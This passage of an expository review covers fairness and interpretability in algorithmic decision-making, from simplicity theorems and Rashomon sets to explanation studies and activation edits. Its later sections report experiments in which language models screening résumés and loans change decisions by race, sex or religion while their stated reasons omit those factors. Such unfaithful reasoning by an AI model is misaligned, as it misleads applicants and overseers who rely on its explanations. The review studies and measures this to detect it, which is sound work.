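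Agarwal also drops the quite restrictive disadvantage condition. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that their results can fail if group A merely has a higher average. In their example, group A averages 0.182 and group D averages 0.174. But group D does better among people who have the more important of two features (0.825 against 0.72) and slightly better among those who lack it (0.05 against 0.047). A rule based on that feature and on group cannot be strictly improved. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison between two groups reverses within categories.

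Agarwal proves, without assuming the disadvantage condition, that for any rule that simplifies and ignores group membership, another rule does strictly better on accuracy, his fairness measure and group D's share of approvals. For a broader class, which includes simple rules that do use group membership, he proves a strict gain in accuracy and fairness with no loss in D's share. He needs the disadvantage condition to guarantee that D's share also rises for this class.

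The earlier rent-payment example shows why dropping the condition helps. If rent payments identify exactly the 250 low-income applicants who would repay, those 250 are the most reliable applicants, and 175 of them belong to group D, so the disadvantage condition fails. The income rule is now a simplification because it treats these people the same as low-income applicants who would default. Following Agarwal's proof, the lender could approve the 175 members of group D first and draw the other 325 borrowers from the high-income applicants. Repayment would rise from 90% to 93.5%, and group D's share from 30% to 54.5%.

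In this case, the lender could also improve on both measures without using applicants' group labels. If it approved all 250 reliable low-income applicants and another 250 with high incomes, 95% of borrowers would repay and half of all borrowers would belong to group D. Lenders can therefore use better information about individuals in place of group labels, which the law may forbid them to use.

### Simplicity is only one route to interpretability

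These results concern a particular kind of simplicity, which a rule can lack and still be readable. "Approve high-income applicants in group D, then hold a lottery" is more complex than a plain lottery, but anyone can follow it. The lender's original income rule is a single sentence, yet as long as income is the only feature that affects repayment, it does not count as simple, because it never mixes people with different chances of repaying. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that no rule that avoids such mixing can be strictly improved.

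Neither proof covers linear models, which add up points for different features, so the theorems don't apply to scorecards like those Rudin recommends. Post-hoc explanations also avoid the problem because they leave the complex model in place, though they may not be faithful to it. Hybrid models, such as those in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026), apply readable rules to some people and a black box to the rest.

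The theorems also compare simple rules with the true f, which nobody knows in practice. Developers have to estimate f from limited data, and a complex model may fit chance patterns that don't recur. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that simpler models often predict new cases better for this reason. The practical question is whether developers can find a simple model that is fair and about as accurate as any other.

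### Searching among equally good models

Several models can often predict almost equally well. Let H be a class of models, such as all scorecards, let L(h) be the error of model h, and let h* be the model in H with the lowest error. For a small tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}

Many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four accounts of a murder disagree. These models can make very different decisions. Two models may each misjudge a different 10% of people, and so disagree on 20%. One may therefore be much fairer than the other.

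A low-income applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, so approving one is as likely to be correct as refusing one. As in the earlier example about wage discrimination, the lender could therefore bring both approval rates to 70% by also approving 200 low-income applicants from group D, without changing the expected share of correct decisions. But the repayment rate among borrowers would fall from 90% to 79%.

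Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, applied this idea to three datasets. They estimated each person's chance p of a positive outcome and started from the most accurate decisions. Reversing one of N decisions lowers expected accuracy by |2p − 1|/N, so they looked for the reversals that would equalise the rate of positive predictions between groups with the smallest loss of accuracy. For the German Credit data (1,000 people) and the Heritage Health data (184,308), removing the gap entirely lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. For the Adult data, used to predict whether someone has a high income, it lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points.

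Choosing a model for accuracy alone and hoping it would be fair worked much less well. In the German data, with a tolerance of two points, taking the fairest of about 40 randomly chosen models would cut the gap by 46%. When the full search closed the gap between men and women in that data, it also reversed decisions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. The search uses the protected attribute directly, and Dai and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about whether this is allowed.

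These results show how much fairness is possible, but not whether a readable model can achieve it. Dai and colleagues allowed any assignment of decisions to people, including ones that no ordinary training method would produce. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) tested readable models in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*. They limited how many features a scorecard could use and how much accuracy it could give up, then calculated the largest possible gaps between groups in each direction.

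The table gives their results for credit card customers in Taiwan. Each figure is the percentage of men the scorecard predicts will default minus the percentage of women, so a negative number means it predicts default more often for women. The accuracy allowance is how far a scorecard's error may rise from the best scorecard's error towards the error of always making the more common prediction.

| Accuracy allowance | Up to 15 non-zero coefficients | Up to 9 non-zero coefficients |
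|---|---|---|
| 1% | −16.0 to +5.9 | No such scorecard |
| 5% | −18.5 to +7.7 | −9.8 to −1.7 |
| 10% | −21.5 to +12.0 | −12.4 to −0.9 |
| 20% | −23.6 to +13.7 | −17.6 to +5.3 |

Some of the larger scorecards favour women and others favour men, so a developer can look for one that treats them about equally. With at most nine coefficients and an allowance of 10% or less, even the scorecard most favourable to women predicts default for them slightly more often than for men. Langlade and colleagues conclude that discrimination is then inevitable in these data. That conclusion is too strong. The figures are averages over five random samples of 500 customers, and the upper limit of −0.9 has a standard deviation of 10.8 points, so a fair small scorecard may well exist in some samples.

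The effect was larger in data on COMPAS defendants. With five coefficients and a 20% allowance, every scorecard predicted reoffending more often for African Americans than for other defendants, by at least 18.7 percentage points on average. In the Adult data, scorecards with fewer than 20 coefficients and the same allowance always predicted high incomes more often for men than for women, so simplicity ruled out demographic parity. It did not rule out equal opportunity, because small scorecards could still favour women when Langlade and colleagues compared only people who actually had high incomes.

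The effect of simplifying a model also depended on its form. Langlade and colleagues tested decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees except that branches can rejoin. On the Taiwanese data with a 1% allowance, cutting the maximum number of decision points from seven to four barely changed the range of possible gaps. The range was −27.9 to +19.3 with a maximum of seven and −27.2 to +18.1 with a maximum of four. However, each decision point can weigh many features at once, so a diagram with four decision points may be harder to read than a scorecard with nine coefficients.

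Finding models that are both small and fair is getting easier. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method that lists near-optimal small trees from best to worst, so a user can stop early and still have the best ones. It also tests the method with an added fairness objective. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026), Heile, McTavish and colleagues approximate the whole set of such trees with orders of magnitude less time and memory than earlier methods, and regularly recover almost all of it.

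### Limits on the search

A model that looks fairer on existing data may not be fairer to the next applicants. Laufer and colleagues give an extreme example in which a rule approves exactly those people in an old dataset who repaid and everyone in a newer one. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and shows no gap between groups on the new data, but it is useless. They argue that a court comparing two models should ask how each is likely to perform in future, and that the complexity of the proposed alternative relative to the original is one indication. Simplicity can therefore count in favour of a fairer model, because a simple model is less likely to have been tailored to past cases.

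Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding a less discriminatory model with the same usefulness is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case quickly. They don't expect this to stop companies from finding such models in practice. In their experiments, randomly generating many alternative models sometimes reduced the gap on new data without making the model less useful. Dai and colleagues found a fast exact method for one version of the problem, in which the goal is to equalise rates of positive predictions across groups and the search may assign any decision to any person.

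When there are more qualified people than places, a search among accurate models can miss most of the fair options. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, point out that there are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants, all equally good for the decision-maker. In a healthcare case study, they sampled near-optimal models and found that many of the less discriminatory allocations never appeared. One reason is that decision-makers usually take the people with the best scores instead of using a lottery. Another is that bias in the data can lead every accurate model to rate some qualified people as risky. The lender has this problem with the 175 low-income members of group D who would repay, since a model that uses only income can't distinguish them from those who would default.

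### Differences between domains

The closest real-world counterpart to the improvement theorem comes from property tax. American counties estimate what each home is worth and tax the owner on that estimate. Most assessors use few facts about each home, so their estimates tend towards the local average. As a result, owners of cheap homes pay too much and owners of expensive homes too little. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied this with data on 26 million sales. For each of 2,059 counties, they built a sparse model from the date of sale and three facts about each home, and then a richer model with up to 12 more facts. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them.

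They also tested whether neighbourhood data from the US census could improve the assessments counties actually use. Among 1,619 counties, 238 showed significant changes in both accuracy and fairness. Both improved in 229 of these, while in the remaining nine, one improved and the other worsened.

Smith and colleagues attribute the difference from fields such as criminal justice largely to how each field defines fairness. A fair property tax is proportional to a home's true value, so a perfectly accurate assessment is perfectly fair. Demographic parity has no such link to accuracy when base rates differ. Even in property tax, greater accuracy can reduce fairness. Successful appeals correct real errors, but in Cook County, Illinois, they do so mostly for the rich. Owners of the most expensive fifth of homes there appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

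The large gains also depend on a low starting point. Counties that already have good models might face more trade-offs, but few seem to have them. In a 2019 survey of assessors' offices, only 16% used statistical valuation models. The most common reason for not using them was a belief that existing methods worked just as well, but one in four respondents said a model's predictions were hard to explain to taxpayers.

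## Whether explanations help people find and correct unfairness

A lender can keep a complex model and explain its outputs afterwards instead of simplifying it. Many researchers expect such explanations to make decisions fairer, because people who can see why a model refused someone should be able to spot bias and correct it. Deck and colleagues looked for this expectation in 175 articles published since 2016 and found seven typical claims. Only 29 of the articles included studies with human participants. The table gives each claim and the main objection to it.

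| Claim about explanations | Main objection |
|---|---|
| They help achieve fairness in general | Definitions of fairness conflict, and a model that everyone understands can still be unfair |
| They let people report whether a model meets a formal definition of fairness | The credit for a protected attribute does not show whether groups fare equally |
| They let people trace the sources of unfairness | The answer depends on unstated assumptions about which differences between people are unjust |
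| They let people reduce unfairness in a model | Suppressing a protected attribute can make predictions worse for a disadvantaged group |
| They help people judge whether a system is fair | Explanations can mislead people, even when nobody intends it |
| They make people see a system as fairer | People should see a system as fair only if it is |
| They let people apply their own ideas of fairness to decisions | Common methods give people poor clues about which outputs to change |

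Some of these claims are about seeing unfairness and others are about reducing it, a distinction Langer and colleagues also drew. An explanation can expose bias without improving decisions. For example, a loan officer who sees bias in an explanation can overrule the model, but this makes decisions more accurate only if the officer overrules it in the right cases.

Making people feel that a system is fair is different from helping them find and correct unfairness. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that conveyed nothing about the system produced about as much trust as real ones. In another, explanations led people to rate a model as fairer even though the researchers had presented it as unfair. An applicant who trusts an unfair lender because of such explanations is worse off than one who complains.

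### What a low attribution leaves out

People often look for bias by checking how much importance SHAP or LIME assigns to a protected attribute. Some researchers have treated a low score as a guarantee of demographic parity. Deck and colleagues object that a low score is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness, because other features may carry the same information and base rates may differ.

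Suppose 450 of the lender's 500 applicants in group A went to North College and 50 went to South College, while in group D the numbers are reversed. The table compares four rules the lender might use. The credits come from the version of SHAP that fills in missing features at random from the whole pool of applicants.

| Rule | SHAP credit for group | Approval rate, group A | Approval rate, group D |
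|---|---|---|---|
| Approve group A and refuse group D | +0.5 or −0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Approve everyone from North College | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Approve everyone with a high income | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| Approve everyone with a high income, plus 200 low-income applicants from group D chosen by lottery | −0.24 to +0.19 | 70% | 70% |

If a lender bases approvals on applicants' college instead of their group, the credit an explanation assigns to group falls from 0.5 to zero, but the gap in approval rates only falls from 100 percentage points to 80. Group gets no credit because changing it on an application never changes the decision. Most of the gap remains because college is correlated with group.

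The income rule also gives group no credit, and its 40-point gap comes from a feature that does predict repayment. The lottery rule takes group into account to close the gap. It is the only one of the four rules that satisfies demographic parity, but anyone who checked that group had zero credit would reject it and accept the college rule.

The version of SHAP that respects correlations between features gave group membership a credit of −0.1 for an approved applicant in group D under the income rule. The credit would be −0.2 under the college rule. A reader can tell from these figures that decisions are linked to group, but not whether college or income is a good reason to refuse someone.

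Deck and colleagues also question the assumption that a model should ignore protected attributes. Following Binns, they argue that ignoring them makes sense only if differences between groups result from people's own choices. They give the example of using standardised tests to predict success at college. Some students can afford coaching and can retake the test, so the same score may mean different things in different groups, and a model that takes group membership into account can adjust for this. Similarly, the language of hate speech varies with its target. If a developer removes group-specific patterns from a model that detects hate speech, the model may rely on the patterns that work best for the majority.

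Explanations can also be made to look fairer than the model they describe.

### Direct bias and proxy bias

People might still find bias by reading explanations of particular cases. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested this with more than 160 crowd workers, who judged the fairness of predictions about whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend. The model used race as an input. Some workers saw a version trained on the raw data, and others saw one trained on data processed to reduce racial bias. The processing changed the model's weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036.

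The experiment compared four kinds of explanation. Two described the whole model, one by listing how much each feature counted and the other by giving results for people in the same demographic categories. The other two justified a single prediction, one by describing similar cases and the other by stating what change to the defendant's details would have altered the result. According to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, the explanations of single predictions were better at exposing unequal treatment of particular defendants. The descriptions of the whole model made people more confident that they understood it, which led them to rate it as fairer.

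Bias was relatively easy to expose in this experiment because an explanation could show that changing a defendant's race would change the prediction. No explanation can show this for an attribute that is not an input, and US law bars lenders from considering protected attributes such as gender.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared direct bias with bias through a proxy. They took about 14,000 loans from the American lending site Prosper and gave each borrower an invented gender, so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. One model used gender, and another instead used the borrower's college, a proxy for gender because some of the colleges were for women only.

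The 350 participants, recruited online in the United States, each judged ten applicants with help from one of these models. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Of the participants, 206 also saw a chart showing how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction.

Goyal and colleagues then told everyone that the model had approved 60% of the men and 40% of the women, which breaches a US guideline that the lower rate should be at least 80% of the higher one. Some participants with the college model also learned which colleges were associated with women. The others learned only that models can discriminate through proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

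The table shows the effects on two measures. The fairness rating is how strongly participants agreed, on a five-point scale, that the system was fair across genders. The parity ratio is the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. The models' own ratio was 0.67. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Comparison | Gender model: fairness rating | Gender model: parity ratio | College model: fairness rating | College model: parity ratio |
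|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations against no explanations, before any disclosure | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| After disclosure of the bias, no explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| After disclosure of the bias and the link to colleges, no explanations | n/a | n/a | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| After disclosure of the bias, with explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| After disclosure of the bias and the link to colleges, with explanations | n/a | n/a | −0.66* | +0.16* |
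| Explanations and disclosure of the bias against neither | −1.01* | +0.01 | −0.27* | −0.03 |
| Explanations and both disclosures against neither | n/a | n/a | −0.46* | +0.03 |

Explanations alone helped people notice that the gender model was unfair, but not that the college model was. With both models, the explanations also made people's decisions less equal. Approvals of women fell by 13 percentage points with the gender model and 7 with the college model, while approvals of men did not change significantly.

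Participants' written comments suggest why. Before the disclosure, some participants who saw the charts wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". They seem to have treated the model's low rating of the college as information about its quality. Even people who knew about the bias sometimes deferred to the model. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

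Explanations also raised measured accuracy, by about four points with the gender model and two with the college model. But women in the invented data were less likely to repay, so predictions that followed the model's bias were sometimes scored as correct. Goyal and colleagues meant the data to represent historical bias. Someone who thought the difference in repayment was genuine and preferred predictive parity to demographic parity might not consider the lower ratio less fair.

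Disclosure helped most when participants had the college model and could see explanations. Telling them about the bias raised the parity ratio by 0.10, and also telling them which colleges were associated with women raised it by 0.16. Without explanations, learning the same facts about the colleges made participants more aware of the unfairness but did not significantly change their decisions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that these participants lacked guidance on how the model had used college in each case.

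However, people who had both explanations and disclosures decided no more fairly than people who had neither. The disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the explanations. The effect of the disclosures is also somewhat uncertain, because no group repeated the task without one. Practice or the questions about fairness everyone answered between rounds may also have contributed.

Explanations of a biased model may do lasting harm. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues on bidding for rental housing, in which such explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they could no longer see the model's predictions.

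### Doubting a model without knowing when it is wrong

Explanations can also make people resist a model. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to decide whether short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers. All three also worked on the survey of 175 articles.

Every participant saw the same 14 biographies with the same recommendations, eight of which were right. The six wrong ones all followed stereotypes, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors. A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw highlights from a model that used relevant words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The rest saw highlights from a model that used words associated with gender, such as "husband", "wife" and "dance".

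On average, participants rated the model with relevant words 3.53 out of 5 for fairness and the model with gendered words 2.54. Both models made the same recommendations on these biographies, so they made the same mistakes about women and men. The ratings reflected how the models appeared to reach their recommendations, not how the recommendations affected each gender.

These opinions influenced how often people overrode the recommendations. Those who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52%, compared with 31% among those who gave the highest. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the highlighted words were about gender. But as people overrode more recommendations, they rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with relevant words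 highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The explanations did change how errors were split between women and men. Without explanations, participants misclassified 41.3% of female professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of male professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 percentage points to 9.7, because participants misclassified fewer women and more men. Relevant highlights widened the gap.

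The gendered highlights therefore made decisions fairer by the standard of equal error rates. But participants achieved this by doubting stereotypical recommendations in general, without getting better at identifying the wrong ones. The experiment favoured this strategy because every mistake in the advice followed a stereotype. If the model's mistakes had tended to go against stereotypes, the same doubts could have widened the gap in error rates.

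The problem with relevant words also applies to the lender. If it removes group from its model and keeps college, its loan officers will see an explanation that lists only education and income. This may make them trust the advice more, even if college is a proxy for group.

Unfaithful explanations probably did not cause these results, because both Goyal and colleagues and Schoeffer and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple model whose weights people can read directly. There is no similar assurance that the reasons language models state for their decisions are faithful.

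As Buijsman noted, explanations have seldom improved other decisions people make with AI advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) adds that in many studies, explanations made people worse at judging when to rely on the AI. Explanations can still make people more confident in their decisions and more convinced that the AI is useful. In some studies, people did perform better with explanations, but it is unclear whether they reasoned better or simply trusted an accurate system more.

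### Displaying a model's bias beside its advice

Goyal and colleagues disclosed the model's bias once, between two rounds of decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) instead showed bias information beside each recommendation. Their 48 non-expert participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates with criminal histories taken from the COMPAS data. The researchers used each history for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, so that all four groups reoffended at the same rate.

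Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with both advice and a chart. The chart showed how biased the model was, which ethnic group the bias harmed, and how much each feature contributed. Daish and colleagues call these charts "fairness explanations". The charts describe a model's bias, whereas Deepak P and colleagues propose explaining decisions by the fairness values those decisions serve.

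The average difference between a participant's rates of refusing parole to Black and white candidates was 27.1 points without AI, 18.8 with AI advice and 14.4 when the charts were added. For men and women, the differences were 22.9, 18.8 and 11.7 points. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts significantly reduced both ethnic and sex bias compared with unaided judgement. They describe the further improvement over AI advice alone as marginal in their summary but significant in their conclusion.

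The unequal numbers of decisions make these comparisons unreliable. The researchers measured the size of each participant's gap, ignoring its direction, so random mistakes increase the average gap even if nobody is biased. This effect is largest when participants make few decisions. If someone judges four Black and four white candidates, one extra mistake lowers their accuracy for one group by 25 percentage points.

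The table compares the reported accuracy gaps with the average gap expected from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time, about as often as the participants were.

| Gap in accuracy, in percentage points | Alone (8 decisions) | AI advice (16 decisions) | AI advice and chart (32 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
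| Expected from chance alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Chance alone could therefore produce the whole decline. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the experiment and judged the extra variability to be insignificant, but these figures suggest otherwise. A repeat with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether chance caused the decline.

Participants' refusals of parole also appeared to become more accurate, with an average of 45.3% correct without AI and 62.8% with the charts. The 45.3% figure is odd. Half of the candidates reoffended and participants were right about 60% of the time overall, so more than half of their refusals should have been correct. Averaging over very few decisions may have distorted this measure as well.

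The researchers simulated both the AI's advice and the bias charts. They set the AI to be right half the time and generated the bias figures at random, so neither could help participants identify the right decision. This gave the researchers control over what participants saw, but it does not show how people would respond to measured bias in a real model. Adding the charts lowered the system's usability score from 72.8 out of 100 with advice alone to 65.2. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

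### Which information helped whom

Explanations of individual outputs helped members of the public notice when a model used gender directly. When the model used college as a proxy for gender, people who saw explanations recognised the unfairness only after learning that the model favoured men. People who saw no explanations also had to learn which colleges were associated with women. Information about the model's bias was more useful than explanations for recognising unfairness by proxy, but neither reliably helped people identify the wrong recommendations.

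A loan officer who knows about a bias still has to decide whom to approve. Suppose the model recommends approving three of five men and two of five women. Approving one more woman would equalise the rates, but the officer cannot tell from the disclosure which of the three remaining women has the best case. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their study, where participants judged applicants one at a time without seeing the whole pool.

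Facts about consequences can also change what people consider fair. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes a study in which people generally opposed using race and gender to assess defendants before trial. Their support rose substantially once they learned that including these features could improve outcomes for minority groups. An explanation that revealed only the use of race would have given them a reason to object without telling them about these possible benefits.

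The lender's managers and developers are better placed than its loan officers to act on facts about bias, because they can change the model for all 1,000 applicants. Goyal and colleagues agree that it would be better to correct a known bias in the model, but note that an organisation using another company's model may be unable to. None of these experiments tested developers, managers, or professionals such as loan officers and parole judges.

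## Language models that give reasons for biased decisions

Researchers can test whether a language model's stated reasons are faithful by changing one fact about a person, seeing whether the decision changes, and checking whether the reasons mention that fact.

### Neutral reasons for unequal decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen 111 real résumés from people in information technology. They changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman and left the qualifications unchanged. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, using one of four wordings. With short prompts like those in earlier studies, interview rates were almost equal across race and sex.

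Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. With details about Meta in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Karvonen and Marks also deleted every phrase praising diversity from the Meta text, in case those phrases had caused the preference, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

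Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasons for keywords and also had GPT-4o read them, and found no mention of race or gender. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet with its built-in reasoning turned on, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but neither appeared in its reasoning.

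A manager reading one of these refusals would probably find nothing wrong with it. The stated reason could be true of the résumé, such as too little relevant experience, and the model may have given it some weight. Someone can detect the unstated influence of the applicant's name only by comparing decisions on two résumés that are identical except for the name.

Removing names from résumés does not eliminate bias. When Karvonen and Marks gave models anonymous résumés that mentioned a college alumni network, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory.

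### Searching for factors that models leave out

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance which factors to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its reasons. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications, but not the decisions on them, and proposes factors that might matter, such as religion or tone of writing.
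2. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of each application, one that adds or strengthens the factor and one that removes it. A further check discards factors whose two versions also differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides on both versions. If the factor has no influence, the pairs with different decisions should split about evenly between the two directions. The more factors the pipeline tests, the stronger the evidence it requires for each.
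4. Another language model reads the reasoning for those pairs and checks whether it uses the factor as a justification. The pipeline reports the factor only if this happens in at most 30% of cases.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on seven models and three tasks: hiring, loan approval and university admissions. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religious affiliation 3.7 percentage points more often than the same applicants with a majority one, or about 90 extra approvals over the 2,500 applications in the test. For one applicant, the model in its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

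The table gives the largest effect for each of five factors that models seldom cited in the loan task.

| Difference between the two versions | Model | Rise in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Minority rather than majority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 |
| Better English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| More formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Minority rather than majority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
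| Female rather than male | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 |

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect of this kind, whether or not it is unfair. A lender has no obvious reason to prefer formal writing, and a preference for good English could disadvantage immigrants, but people have to judge whether such effects are unfair. The pipeline can also detect only the factors proposed in its first step. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to follow particular preferences, the pipeline detected 34 of the 40 that the model was told to hide and set aside all 40 that the model stated openly.

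One of the seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast, was much more open. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, it sometimes wrote that an applicant's background "adds diversity value". In loan decisions, it tended to note demographic facts and call them irrelevant. Its biases still exist, according to Arcuschin and colleagues, so its openness did not make its decisions fair. Mentioning race also does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful, because a model that calls race irrelevant may still decide differently when race changes.

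Training a model to reason at length did not help either. The pipeline found the same number of uncited factors in the loan decisions of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as in those of a related model without that training.

Researchers can also ignore the stated reasons and estimate a model's criteria from its decisions. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of freelancer profiles and project descriptions, varying each attribute independently. A weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Gender and ethnicity had little effect on average, but the same credentials counted for more in some groups than in others. The weights are something like a scorecard for an opaque model, but this simpler approximation may mislead some candidates.

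### Whether asking for reasons changes the decision

Asking a model to explain its decision can change the decision. In tests by Karvonen and Marks, the racial gap that appeared when the prompt included details about Meta disappeared when the commercial models had to reason before answering. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how giving reasons affected the decisions of 18 models. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, activities and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and either sex. The models either compared each variant with the original or scored every résumé separately. In half of the tests, the models had to explain their verdict or score in two or three sentences before giving it.

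On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups rose from 0.065 to 0.072 in the comparisons and from 0.063 to 0.072 in the scoring. Some models became fairer and others less fair, and Tan and colleagues found no statistically significant tendency in either direction. The increase is too small and uneven to show that explanations make models less fair, nor does it suggest that they make models fairer. A lender that starts requiring written reasons for transparency should therefore test its approval rates again.

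Comparing résumés in pairs can also create the appearance of bias. In 41,717 paired comparisons, *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that forcing a model to pick one of two candidates produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 between groups. This gap came from the order and format of the options rather than genuine bias. Tan and colleagues guarded against this effect by allowing ties and running each comparison in both orders.

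### Repairing a model from the inside

Instructions not to discriminate had failed, so Karvonen and Marks changed the activations of four models with openly available weights. Their method relies on the finding that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of a model's activations.

First, they ran the model on short artificial scenarios about people of different races and averaged its activations for each group. Let r₊ and r₋ be the two averages at a given layer. The difference between them points from one group towards the other. They divided each component of this difference by its standard deviation σ, so that components with naturally large values would not dominate, and added a tiny constant ε to avoid dividing by zero:

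d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε)

Scaling d to length 1 gives the direction u. The projection of an activation v onto u, written v · u, measures how far v lies along that direction. The midpoint between the two groups' averages is

b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

Whenever the model processes a résumé, the edit moves each activation to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If the lender used such a model and the average projections were 4 for group A and 2 for group D, b would be 3. The edit would raise a group D applicant's projection from 1.5 to 3 and lower a group A applicant's from 4.2 to 3, leaving everything at right angles to u unchanged. Karvonen and Marks repeated the process for gender and applied both edits at every layer and every position in the text.

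Setting the projection to zero would be simpler, but zero may be far from any value the later layers normally receive, and in early trials this left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

After the midpoint edit, the remaining gaps in interview rates were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the preference for candidates from historically Black colleges, even though its directions came from scenarios that did not involve colleges. This suggests the models had been inferring race from the college rather than simply rating Howard above Georgetown. The loss of general ability, measured by a knowledge test called MMLU, varied between models.

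| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

Interpretability serves fairness here, but only for people with access to the model's internals. A refused applicant learns nothing from the edit and still receives whatever reason the model writes. That reason may be less misleading than before, because race, which it leaves out, now has less influence on the decision, but nobody has shown that it faithfully describes the rest of the decision. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet normally cannot make the edit, but it can still submit paired résumés and compare the results.

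Looking inside a model can also help developers find where a preference came from. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. Post-training made the hiring advantages of female and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled a penalty for disabled candidates. In the later layers of Olmo 3 32B, it shifted the representations of women and Black people towards higher odds of hiring and those of disabled people towards lower odds. Olmo's training data is public, and Wang and colleagues found that the safety portion rarely discussed equality for disabled people, which they think may explain the difference.

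Activations may reveal differences that a model's outputs don't. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction in the activations of three small open models that represents a user's expertise. Pushing Llama 3 8B away from expertise cut its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%, so the direction influences decisions. They also report that a user's stated race or gender shifted the models' activations along this direction even when the reading level of the answers stayed the same. The evidence for this shift is weaker, since a caption in the paper describes the differences by race and gender as not significant.

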